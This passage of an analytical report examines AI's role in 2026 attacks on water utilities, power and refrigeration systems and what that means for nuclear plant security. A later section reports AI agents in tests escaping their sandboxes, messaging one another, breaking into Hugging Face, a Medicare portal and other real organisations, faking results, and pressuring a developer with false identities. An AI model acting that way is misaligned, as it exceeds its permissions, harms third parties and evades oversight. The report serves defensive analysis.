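The evidence on speed is strong, but the times range from minutes to days. Models took minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory, where they were helped by default passwords and equipment that accepted commands without checking who sent them. In Zero Energy, which had neither weakness, the typical times were 15 and 43 hours. The models and their goals were different, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much better security slows an attack. It does suggest that hardening a network can turn an attack that ends before anyone notices into one that lasts several shifts, giving a security team a better chance to catch it.

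An attack that takes hours may still be faster than an organisation can react. Haigh advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, which is hard for a waterworks that has to interrupt its service to install an update. At $168 a run, an attacker could also afford to try many networks and fail at most of them.

For common equipment with public documentation, AI seems to supply some of the knowledge that attackers used to lack, which is a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. Booz Allen's models had no manuals for the laboratory but still worked out what the devices were, which ones mattered and how to operate some of them, tasks that a specialist used to do. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an AI model giving similar help in a real intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

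But experts designed all these tests. They connected the models to the right software, chose achievable goals and, in Booz Allen's case, reviewed the dangerous steps. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. None of the tests compared how amateurs did on the same task with and without AI, which is needed to find out whether AI makes an amateur dangerous.

An amateur would also have to get hold of a suitable model. The companies that run the most capable models train them to refuse requests for attacks and monitor how customers use them. AISI removed such safeguards for Zero Energy. That barrier may not last. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are four to six months behind the best, and he expected some of these to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

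### The distance from a reactor

To overheat a reactor's fuel, an attacker would need process knowledge beyond how a common PLC works. Booz Allen's model only had to make an arm move once. It didn't have to know what the factory was making, defeat any backups or keep the machinery in a harmful state while a crew tried to recover it. None of the published results measures an attack on a reactor's safety systems.

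The models in these tests could also exchange data with the systems they attacked, and much of their success depended on this. Booz Allen's model could correct its mistake with the display because it could see that its first attempt had failed. Claude could replace a broken tool at the simulated waterworks for the same reason. A one-way gateway would stop an attacker outside the plant from sending such corrections. An insider could perhaps carry in a computer with a model running on it, but that attack, like any insider attack, would depend on a person getting past the guards and screening.

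The models in these tests also could not have damaged anything irreplaceable. AISI can reset a range and start another attempt, whereas the attackers who put TRITON into a real safety controller made one mistake and shut down the plant. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten would probably fail on its first attempt, and at a nuclear plant that failure could trip the reactor, alert the staff and make the plant harder to attack.

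A useful test would need a copy of a plant's digital protection system, the barrier in front of it, a backup of a different design and trained operators trying to keep the fuel cool. It would also need a realistic simulation of the reactor, so that an attack counted as successful only if the fuel overheated, not just if the system accepted a command. If a government has run such a test, it may well have kept the results secret. Without published results, nobody can cite a percentage for how often AI would defeat a reactor's safety systems, or claim that tests have shown it can't.

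The existing results apply more directly to any small reactor that accepts remote commands and so relies on passwords and software to keep intruders out. AISI's newest results concern defences of this kind. A designer who plans to rely on these defences should assume that an attacker will have a model at least as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, because the reactor will probably operate for decades.

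## What attackers have done to real infrastructure, and AI's part in it

In 2026 hackers locked American water utilities out of their own pumps, disabled a small British power plant for four days and ruined the refrigeration in hundreds of French shops. Western officials mostly blame groups linked to Iran, which has been in an armed conflict with the United States since about the end of February. The damage is fairly well documented, but it is less certain who caused it, and there is often very little evidence that AI helped.

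### A water utility in Monterrey

The best evidence of AI being used in a real intrusion comes from a case that caused no physical damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder stole large amounts of data from several Mexican government organisations. In January the same intruder got into the office network of greater Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The utility serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help analyse the ones about the utility.

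Dragos went through more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts that AI had written. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for planning and most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Claude wrote the intruder's 17,000-line main tool and kept revising it when parts failed. A separate program for controlling hacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

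The intruder had asked Claude to survey the office network and had shown no interest in pumps. A server on that network linked the offices to the industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude identified it as a likely route to the controls, although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems. The server's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

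Dragos concluded that the intruder had no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment, so Claude filled a gap by identifying which computer mattered. This supports the view that AI can replace scarce experts, but recognising the server that leads to a waterworks is much easier than knowing what to do with the waterworks. Claude's methods were all publicly known. Dragos wrote that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities and that it had not seen the autonomous attacks on infrastructure that some public discussion describes.

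The company also argues that preventive measures alone are becoming insufficient and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. It sells that kind of monitoring, and in Monterrey a preventive measure, the password, worked. The argument is still reasonable. If searching for control systems takes an intruder almost no extra effort, more intruders will do it, and some will find a server that still has its default password.

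### Controllers on the open internet

The attacks that American agencies attribute to Iran have mostly been cruder. On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the NSA published a warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, which they expanded on 22 July. They judged that an Iran-linked group had been disrupting PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. In a few cases, this interrupted operations and cost the owners money.

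The PLCs were connected directly to the internet without adequate protection, and the hackers reached them with the manufacturers' programming software. They altered or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. In July the agencies added that some of the changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site, the hackers' version of the program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

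This is the most disturbing detail in either version of the warning, because TRITON's makers sought something similar at the Saudi petrochemical plant. Here it probably took much less work, because the victims apparently kept at least some of their shutdown functions in the same exposed PLC that ran everyday operations, so anyone who could change the everyday functions could also change the shutdown functions.

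The agencies don't mention AI in their account of the group's methods. They call the 2026 attacks similar to an earlier campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but don't say outright that CyberAv3ngers was behind them. The earlier campaign compromised at least 75 devices from November 2023 onwards, and CPO Magazine reports that one victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. AI models were far weaker then, so Iranian hackers evidently didn't need today's models to disrupt a badly protected controller.

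Some of the controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program. In April, the FBI, CISA and NSA advised owners to keep it set to block them except during updates. Like the one-way gateway at a nuclear plant, the switch works equally well against an unskilled hacker and a very capable AI model.

Hackers also claim more than they have done. In June an Iran-linked group called Handala announced that it had broken into Cal Water, which has nearly 500,000 customer connections in California, and that it could have cut off the water. According to *Iran-linked group claims it hacked CA water utility serving the Central Valley* (Ferris, 2026), the proof that Iranian state media displayed was apparently a customer's bill. A bill suggests that somebody saw customer records, but it is not evidence that they had access to a pump.

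### The American water systems

Hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Towns began telling residents about problems at their water plants between 26 and 28 July, and officials in Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency, OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports.

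Utilities outside Minnesota were also affected. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the hackers changed the network addresses and passwords of internet-connected PLCs, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some lost water pressure and some had flooding. In August Greig put the number of states at 12 or more.

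Hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant, and only the water tower kept the supply going (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). The tower stores water high above the houses, so gravity keeps the pipes under pressure while the pumps are off. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* explains that if nobody can refill the tower, the pressure eventually drops and dirty water can flow back into the pipes. For this reason, a utility may tell people to boil their water even if nobody has tampered with its treatment, as Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly did.

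Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. SecureWorld credits stored water, quick reactions and staff who could switch to manual procedures, and calls the margin in Minnesota narrow. That seems right for a small town, where the water in a tower might last a day or so and only a few people may know how to run the plant by hand.

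The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definitive conclusion. According to CPO Magazine, President Trump doubted that Iran was involved and pointed to the Minnesota authorities instead. The attacks resemble those the agencies had described eight days before the FBI's warning, but this is weak evidence of Iran's involvement because many other people could find an exposed controller and change its password. The intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

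No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI on the water systems.

### The warning about AI-written scripts

Some press coverage made a connection with AI anyway, because of a second official warning. On 19 August, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American companies in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts from public information about these controllers, and had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies thought the purpose was to explore targets and prepare for later disruption. They reported no physical damage and blamed nobody.

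The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. That may well be true, and it fits the laboratory results on common equipment, but they don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts or how skilled the hackers were without it.

Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, connected the scripts with the attacks on water systems because both involved the same kind of device, PLCs. However, the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers, and the August scripts were for Siemens controllers. The same people could be responsible for both, since the Iran-linked group in the earlier warning had targeted both brands. But the Siemens scripts are not evidence that AI helped anyone attack Rockwell controllers.

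Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that such reconnaissance is "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half takes little effort. He is probably right about small waterworks. In July, attackers caused flooding by changing some addresses and passwords, which they could have done without understanding the pumps. At a plant with independent protection, the second half is harder than the first, as TRITON's makers found.

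The list of targeted models includes some safety controllers. A factory that has left one exposed to the internet has a more serious problem than a town that has to run its pumps by hand for a day.

### The British power plant

On 22 August The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a power plant in Britain. The break-in happened in July, at about the time the American water attacks began, and the plant was out of action for four days. Sabin writes that the break-in prompted a shutdown, which could mean the owners switched the plant off as a precaution. According to a Times article in nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a 'warning shot'* (2026), however, the attack itself disabled the plant.

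An unnamed government source said that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and far below the size at which generators must by law report cyber incidents. A government has a reason to play down a successful attack, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also received no reports of power cuts connected with this one. The source's description rules out a nuclear power station, since each of Britain's has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts or more.

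Nobody has published what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. No evidence of AI use has come out, which is unsurprising given how few details are public.

### Refrigeration in French shops

The most destructive of these attacks hit freezers. On 11 and 12 October someone changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers in more than 700 French shops, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Fires broke out, equipment was ruined and the shops lost food worth an estimated tens of millions of euros. On 2 November a second wave affected shops in at least nine European countries, along with French storage sites for blood products, according to a Persian-language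 HeadTopics report.

The attribution is firmer here than in the American cases. On 9 November the French government formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command, and the French judiciary issued international arrest warrants for three of the unit's members. American agencies treat Shahid Kaveh and CyberAv3ngers as two names for one group. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the French accusation.

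The claim that AI was involved is based mainly on the opinion of an Israeli incident-response specialist, who told NPR that AI appeared to have helped the hackers understand industrial refrigeration quickly. In early December, Ynet still described the extent of AI's role in the attacks as unclear.

Claroty's 28-minute experiment makes the specialist's opinion more plausible. A Claroty executive told Axios that it involved equipment from Danfoss, one of the makes that the French attackers hit, and used about $6 worth of AI processing. So the hackers could have had cheap help with this kind of controller. But they may not have needed it, because refrigeration technicians routinely change defrost settings and the hackers may have learned how from a manual. AI would probably have been more useful for repeating the change in hundreds of shops within two days.

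### What CyberAv3ngers has been setting up

At the end of the year, evidence came from the attackers' own computers rather than from particular attacks. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, described the work of Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers and had followed CyberAv3ngers for about nine months.

The group's interest in AI goes back at least two years. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to CyberAv3ngers. The account users had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for PLCs and for help with scripts. In October 2026, Recorded Future found that servers the group's operators probably use had software for accessing many AI models through a single interface, as well as chat programs for Persian speakers. The company also saw computers in the group's network exchanging data with servers that host Anthropic's Claude.

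An organisation that goes to this trouble probably intends to use AI regularly. The arrangement would also make a ban less effective, because users banned by one AI company could switch to another company's model. But plenty of ordinary businesses use the same software, and a connection to a server that hosts Claude doesn't reveal what anyone asked it. Recorded Future has not confirmed any particular misuse, tied these servers to the refrigeration attacks, or established whether AI played a part in those attacks. It found some of the group's infrastructure "primed for use" in late November, but no sign of a new target.

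Other hackers have used AI agents that carry out break-ins largely by themselves. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX, a free agent of this kind, on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. The count doesn't show how many attacks took place, and some of the servers may belong to people testing their own networks. On 30 November, CISA announced that it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at government bodies and infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but it gave no number. It said the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but "do not change" the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they look for.

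### AI or the war?

The war explains the attacks of 2026 at least as well as that year's improvement in AI does. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI was. "What they have done is they've taken the gloves off," he said. Mueller's company had seen more probing of exposed industrial equipment, but he found it hard to tell how much of it involved AI.

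In early 2024, Stuart Madnick argued that attackers already had the capability and opportunity and lacked only motivation. The events of 2026 fit his argument well, because hackers linked to a state at war did on a larger scale what they had been able to do in 2023.

| Target | Exposure to the internet | Physical effect | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | Control server reachable from the hacked office network | None | Shown |
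| PLCs at American organisations, from March | Direct | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases | None known |
| American water utilities, from late July | Direct | Loss of control, some pressure loss and flooding | None known |
| British power plant, July | Not public | Out of action for four days, no reported power cuts | None known |
| Siemens PLCs in the US, August warning | Direct | None reported | Shown, according to US agencies |
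| French shops, October | Direct | Fires, ruined equipment and spoiled food | Suspected |
| Firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, August to October | Direct | None reported | Suspected |

Investigators say they found AI at work in two cases, neither of which broke anything. AI may also have been used in the destructive attacks, though nobody has shown that it was. Investigators know about its role in Monterrey because they obtained the intruder's files. A shop with a burnt-out freezer has only the changed setting to examine, and the setting looks the same whether the hacker learned about it from a chatbot or a manual. Any proof would be on the attackers' computers or in an AI company's records.

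So "none known" is weak evidence that attackers didn't use AI, but better evidence that they didn't need it, because the methods in most of these cases were simple enough for people to use without it.

### What the victims had in common

Most of the victims had put a controller where anyone on the internet could find it, though often they may not have known. The August warning points out that outside contractors may have remote access to a PLC without the owner realising that it is exposed, much the same mistake as with the consultant's private line at Davis-Besse.

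They were also mostly small. Towns and supermarkets rarely employ anyone to secure their pumps or freezers, and the British plant was too small for the reporting rules to apply. The US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to OPB. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

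The hacked equipment generally carried out whatever commands it received. A shop's refrigeration controller accepted a harmful setting just as it would have accepted a safe one, and apparently no separate device prevented the damage. The towns that suffered little harm had something the hackers couldn't change over the network, such as a full water tower or an employee who could start a pump by hand.

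### Whether any of this applies to a nuclear plant

None of the known targets was a nuclear plant, although Axios illustrated its December article with a picture of one. The August warning lists the six sectors the hackers targeted most, and nuclear, which the US government counts as a separate sector, is not among them. Recorded Future saw the group probing firewalls in six countries (Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia), none of which has a nuclear power station.

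That is less reassuring than it looks, because the hackers seem to have chosen many of their victims by searching for controllers exposed to the internet. The list of victims is therefore weak evidence of whom they would most like to attack. A nuclear plant that keeps its controllers off the internet would not have come up in the search. These cases don't show what would happen if the same people set out to attack a reactor and were prepared to spend years on it.

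The cases weaken one reassuring argument, that states capable of physical sabotage hold back for fear of the consequences. If France is right, a branch of Iran's armed forces sabotaged the refrigeration in hundreds of shops, and caused fires, in a country Iran wasn't fighting. Nuclear operators should no longer count on such restraint.

The closest parallel in capability to an attack on a nuclear plant's cooling is the disabled shutdown and alarm functions in the American PLCs. An attacker who did the same to a nuclear plant's ordinary controls would still have to get past the separate reactor protection system and operators with independent displays. The parallel would be much closer for a new design that put control and protection on shared equipment, and regulators would have good reason to refuse such a design.

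The British case suggests a more likely outcome. If hackers forced a large nuclear plant to shut down for four days, replacement power would cost the owner about $4 million at the rate Joe Weiss estimated in 2008. Losing the plant's output would have a noticeable effect on the grid, unlike the loss of the small British plant. The equipment that cools the fuel after a shutdown would still be working.

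Monterrey is the better guide to how an attack on a nuclear plant might begin, because the intruder started in the offices, as the hackers did at Wolf Creek and Kudankulam. Claude found a server there that let office staff both monitor and control the waterworks, so one correct password might have been enough to take control. An AI model in a nuclear plant's office network might find a similar-looking server showing the reactor's temperatures and pressures. If those readings had arrived through a one-way gateway, a model that guessed the password could read every number but could not send a command back.

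## AI agents that act without instruction, and AI tools inside nuclear plants

The intruder in Monterrey chose the victim and told Claude what to do. In other cases in 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. An agent that strayed from its task in this way might in principle tamper with industrial equipment, with no human attacker involved. AI that a plant's own managers had installed could also harm the plant.

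### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models, mainly an unreleased research model, could attack software. In each of the 898 tasks, the model was supposed to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round the controls that kept them off the internet, left one another messages on an internal system and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

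The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read online that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

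In the second case, an OpenAI agent was doing a much more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicine. On 18 June, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

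OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was a more serious problem than the damage. The company discovered the breach on 11 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

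After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations. The models were looking for a piece of text hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open.

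At one organisation, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. At another, a security company, a model stole credentials and used them to gain further access. The third lost control of an internet-facing application. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but decided otherwise, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof of a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it worked out that its target was not part of the exercise. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this, because three accidents are not a controlled comparison.

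### How close the agents came to machinery

The agents in these accounts reached research servers, a statistics portal and some company databases. None of the accounts mentions industrial equipment such as pumps, and none of the agents had a reason to look for it.

That is only partly reassuring, because they also had no reason to avoid one. When Anthropic's research model couldn't reach the target it was supposed to attack, it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. The PLCs that hackers disrupted in Minnesota were also connected to the internet. If an equally confused model had found an exposed waterworks controller, it might well have treated the controller as part of the exercise.

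Tests on industrial equipment therefore need particular care. If a cyber range with simulated machinery had an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, a model instructed to interfere with a simulated controller could find a real one and interfere with that instead. Booz Allen kept its model factory isolated and had people approve the dangerous steps, which looks like a sensible minimum for anyone repeating the experiment.

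A stray agent is much less likely to disable a reactor's cooling. It would face the same barriers and backups as a human attacker. The agents at Hugging Face were persistent enough to keep going for days, but an agent looking for a test answer or a health statistic would gain nothing from overheating the fuel, which makes such an accident implausible.

People are still a more immediate danger to power supplies than AI agents. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts two stories from Germany that broke within days of each other. Researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that had been using an obscure wiki to communicate, while saboteurs physically attacked the electricity system.

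In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase started a rumour that AI was responsible. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin encouraged it by repeating an unnamed contact's theory, although he also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. According to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators traced the aviation problem to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

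### Warning signs, or tests with the safeguards off?

Nate Soares called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses, in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. Soares directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expects more autonomous cyberattacks if AI development continues on its present course.

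Sceptics reply that the models' attacks were hardly surprising, because people at OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards and told the models to attack things. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added that stories about dangerous models also make the models seem powerful, which helps a company that needs to raise money.

The sceptics have an important point, since Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring that catch misuse, but the test models still had their safety training, which did not stop them in two of the three incidents. An operator who runs a model without those filters, or downloads one that never had any, would be relying on training alone.

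The sceptics' explanation fits the Medicare case less well, because the agent had been asked about medicine spending and not told to attack anything. The public accounts don't say which safeguards it was running with. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, also hadn't been given a hacking task in July when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising on random web pages. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. The incidents vary enormously in seriousness, so the count is better evidence that such behaviour recurs than of how dangerous it is.

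Some critics blame the companies more than the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May. California sued the company on 17 November, alleging that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

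The Associated Press timeline describes another test of Mythos 5, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model invented false identities to pressure a software developer into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack once it began, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave like this. A plant that let an agent operate equipment would still need a way to cut it off without its cooperation, such as a switch that disconnects it.

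### What American plants have installed

Nuclear plants use AI mostly to handle their large volume of paperwork. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to plants across North America (Atomic Canyon, 2026). The company developed it with three industry bodies, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of faults and near misses so that plants can learn from one another. An engineer types a question in plain language, and NIVA answers with citations to the records it used. It can also search past events by meaning or keyword. A function that guides staff through technical problems was still in development. NIVA's users include Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors.

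Other software sorts condition reports, which plant workers file when they notice something wrong, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reading these reports and deciding which ones matter for safety, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Nuclearn, a company in Phoenix, sells AI that helps with this sorting, and Idaho National Laboratory has built its own tool for it.

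Nuclearn has since turned to tools that deal more directly with plant equipment. In July it launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers tell real faults from nuisance alarms (Nuclearn, 2026). The company says several plants already use it. In August it announced plans for AI that would use data from training simulators to help operators make decisions.

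According to their developers, these tools can't start a pump, move a control rod or change the limit at which a reactor shuts down automatically. AI that monitors equipment reads from the plant historian, a database that stores copies of sensor readings. If that database is on the outer side of a one-way gateway, the software can't send anything back, so its advice has no effect unless a person acts on it.

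Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, would come closer to the control room. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research that pairs it with generative AI to explain faults clearly to operators. PRO-AID diagnoses faults using automated reasoning, which applies logical rules to what engineers know about the plant. Suppose one meter shows 100 litres a second entering a pipe and another shows 90 leaving it. The two flows should match, so either the pipe leaks or one of the meters is wrong, and other readings may show which. The language model then puts the result into words.

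This is a sensible division of labour, because an engineer can check a chain of logical rules in a way that nobody can check a language model's reasoning. But operators would mostly see the explanation, which can be clear and still misstate the diagnosis. In April 2025 PRO-AID was not yet in any commercial plant, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*. The laboratory later declined to tell Communications of the ACM whether it had any safeguards to ensure the tool was used properly, according to the magazine's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*.

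Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at Argonne, told the Journal that if a machine takes over some lower-level tasks, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". He also expects utilities to move their monitoring staff to one central site. That would save money but leave fewer people at each reactor who know the equipment.

### Reactors that mostly run themselves

At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, described AI that would help design reactors, speed up their licensing and monitor their operation. One of his slides gave a figure of less than five per cent for "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

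Bahran was describing an aspiration, and parts of what he said were more cautious than the slide. He spoke of keeping humans in the loop on design, and the operating software he described would "recommend" actions to staff. The department has since funded the broader idea, spending $60 million on Prometheus, a three-year project to speed up everything from manufacturing and licensing to operations. Industry partners have committed more than $200 million, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

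Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told 404 Media that the plans amounted to "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". She called this unheard of in other fields where a failure can kill people, and particularly objected to combining it with safety analysis written by AI. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who has worked with the IAEA and the NRC, attended the talk and worries that small mistakes by AI could cascade into a serious accident, or that people could lose "the know-how and safety culture to act as required".

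Guerra's second concern seems more serious for cooling. If AI made a mistake while running the turbine or the feedwater, a separate protection system should still trip the reactor. After that, the plant may need people who can start a pump by hand or recognise a false reading, and the five per cent figure doesn't apply during accidents. Operators who rarely intervene in normal operation will have had less practice for this. Simulator training can make up for some of the lost practice, and airlines rely on it for the same reason, but the owner has to keep paying for it in a plant designed to save on staff.

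The case for more autonomy is strongest for reactors that stay cool without pumps or people, because they can better tolerate a poorly practised crew. Bahran's slide gave a figure for the crew's involvement but not for how long the fuel would stay cool without them.

### Bad advice that staff accept

An AI tool with no connection to any equipment can still contribute to an accident if people act on what it tells them. The industry learned from the Three Mile Island accident how much a warning in the files can matter. In September 1977, a year and a half before that accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that a computer worm infected in 2003. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and wasn't harmed. An engineer at the company that built the reactor wrote memos urging it to warn other plants with the same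 design, but the company didn't send a warning in time. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake.

The industry founded INPO after the accident partly so that such warnings would get through. A tool like NIVA could help by finding the Davis-Besse report for an engineer who didn't know which words to search for. But if it left the report out, the engineer might conclude that nothing similar had ever happened.

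Sorting software can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant files 10,000 condition reports a year, that 100 of them matter for safety, and that the AI wrongly marks 2 of those 100 as minor. If a person rereads every report marked minor and catches nine in ten of the AI's mistakes, about one important report is missed every five years. If that person, after months of seeing the AI get it right, rereads only one in ten of those reports, about 1.8 important reports are missed each year. That is about nine times as many, with no change in the AI's error rate.

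People working without the AI also miss reports. If they would have missed five of the 100, the plant is still better off with the AI and a careless reader. But different people tend to miss different reports, while one program used at many plants could misjudge the same kind of fault at all of them, which would be a common-cause failure across the fleet.

A flawed safety document can do damage for longer because engineers build from it. A day after shutdown, the fuel in the 3,000 MW reactor from the decay-heat example boils away 22 tonnes of water an hour. An AI-written analysis might multiply 22 by 24, get 528 tonnes for the first day and recommend a 600-tonne tank, which seems to leave a margin. The multiplication is correct, but the fuel gives off more heat in the earlier hours, so the true amount is about 730 tonnes and the tank would run dry after roughly 18 hours. An experienced engineer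 would probably catch an error this simple. In an analysis of several thousand pages, some errors are much harder to see, and polished writing doesn't help a reviewer find them.

FedScoop reports that the NRC is also exploring AI to make licensing and inspections more efficient. The regulator's review should catch mistakes the applicant missed, but if both relied on similar models, they might overlook the same ones. The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, says she wants staff to know how to challenge an AI's output and "when human judgment must prevail". One practical way to do that would be for a person to calculate the most important numbers before seeing the AI's version.

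### What regulators ask for

An American operator that wants to use AI in a safety-related role must either get the NRC's approval or document why the effect on the events in the plant's safety analysis would be minimal. An NRC spokeswoman told Communications of the ACM that the agency had not yet received any request to use AI in the activities it regulates, so AI has spread first where it needs no approval. Drawing the line at safety-related roles is reasonable for the equipment itself, but it leaves the use of AI to sort defect reports unregulated, even when the defects are in safety equipment.

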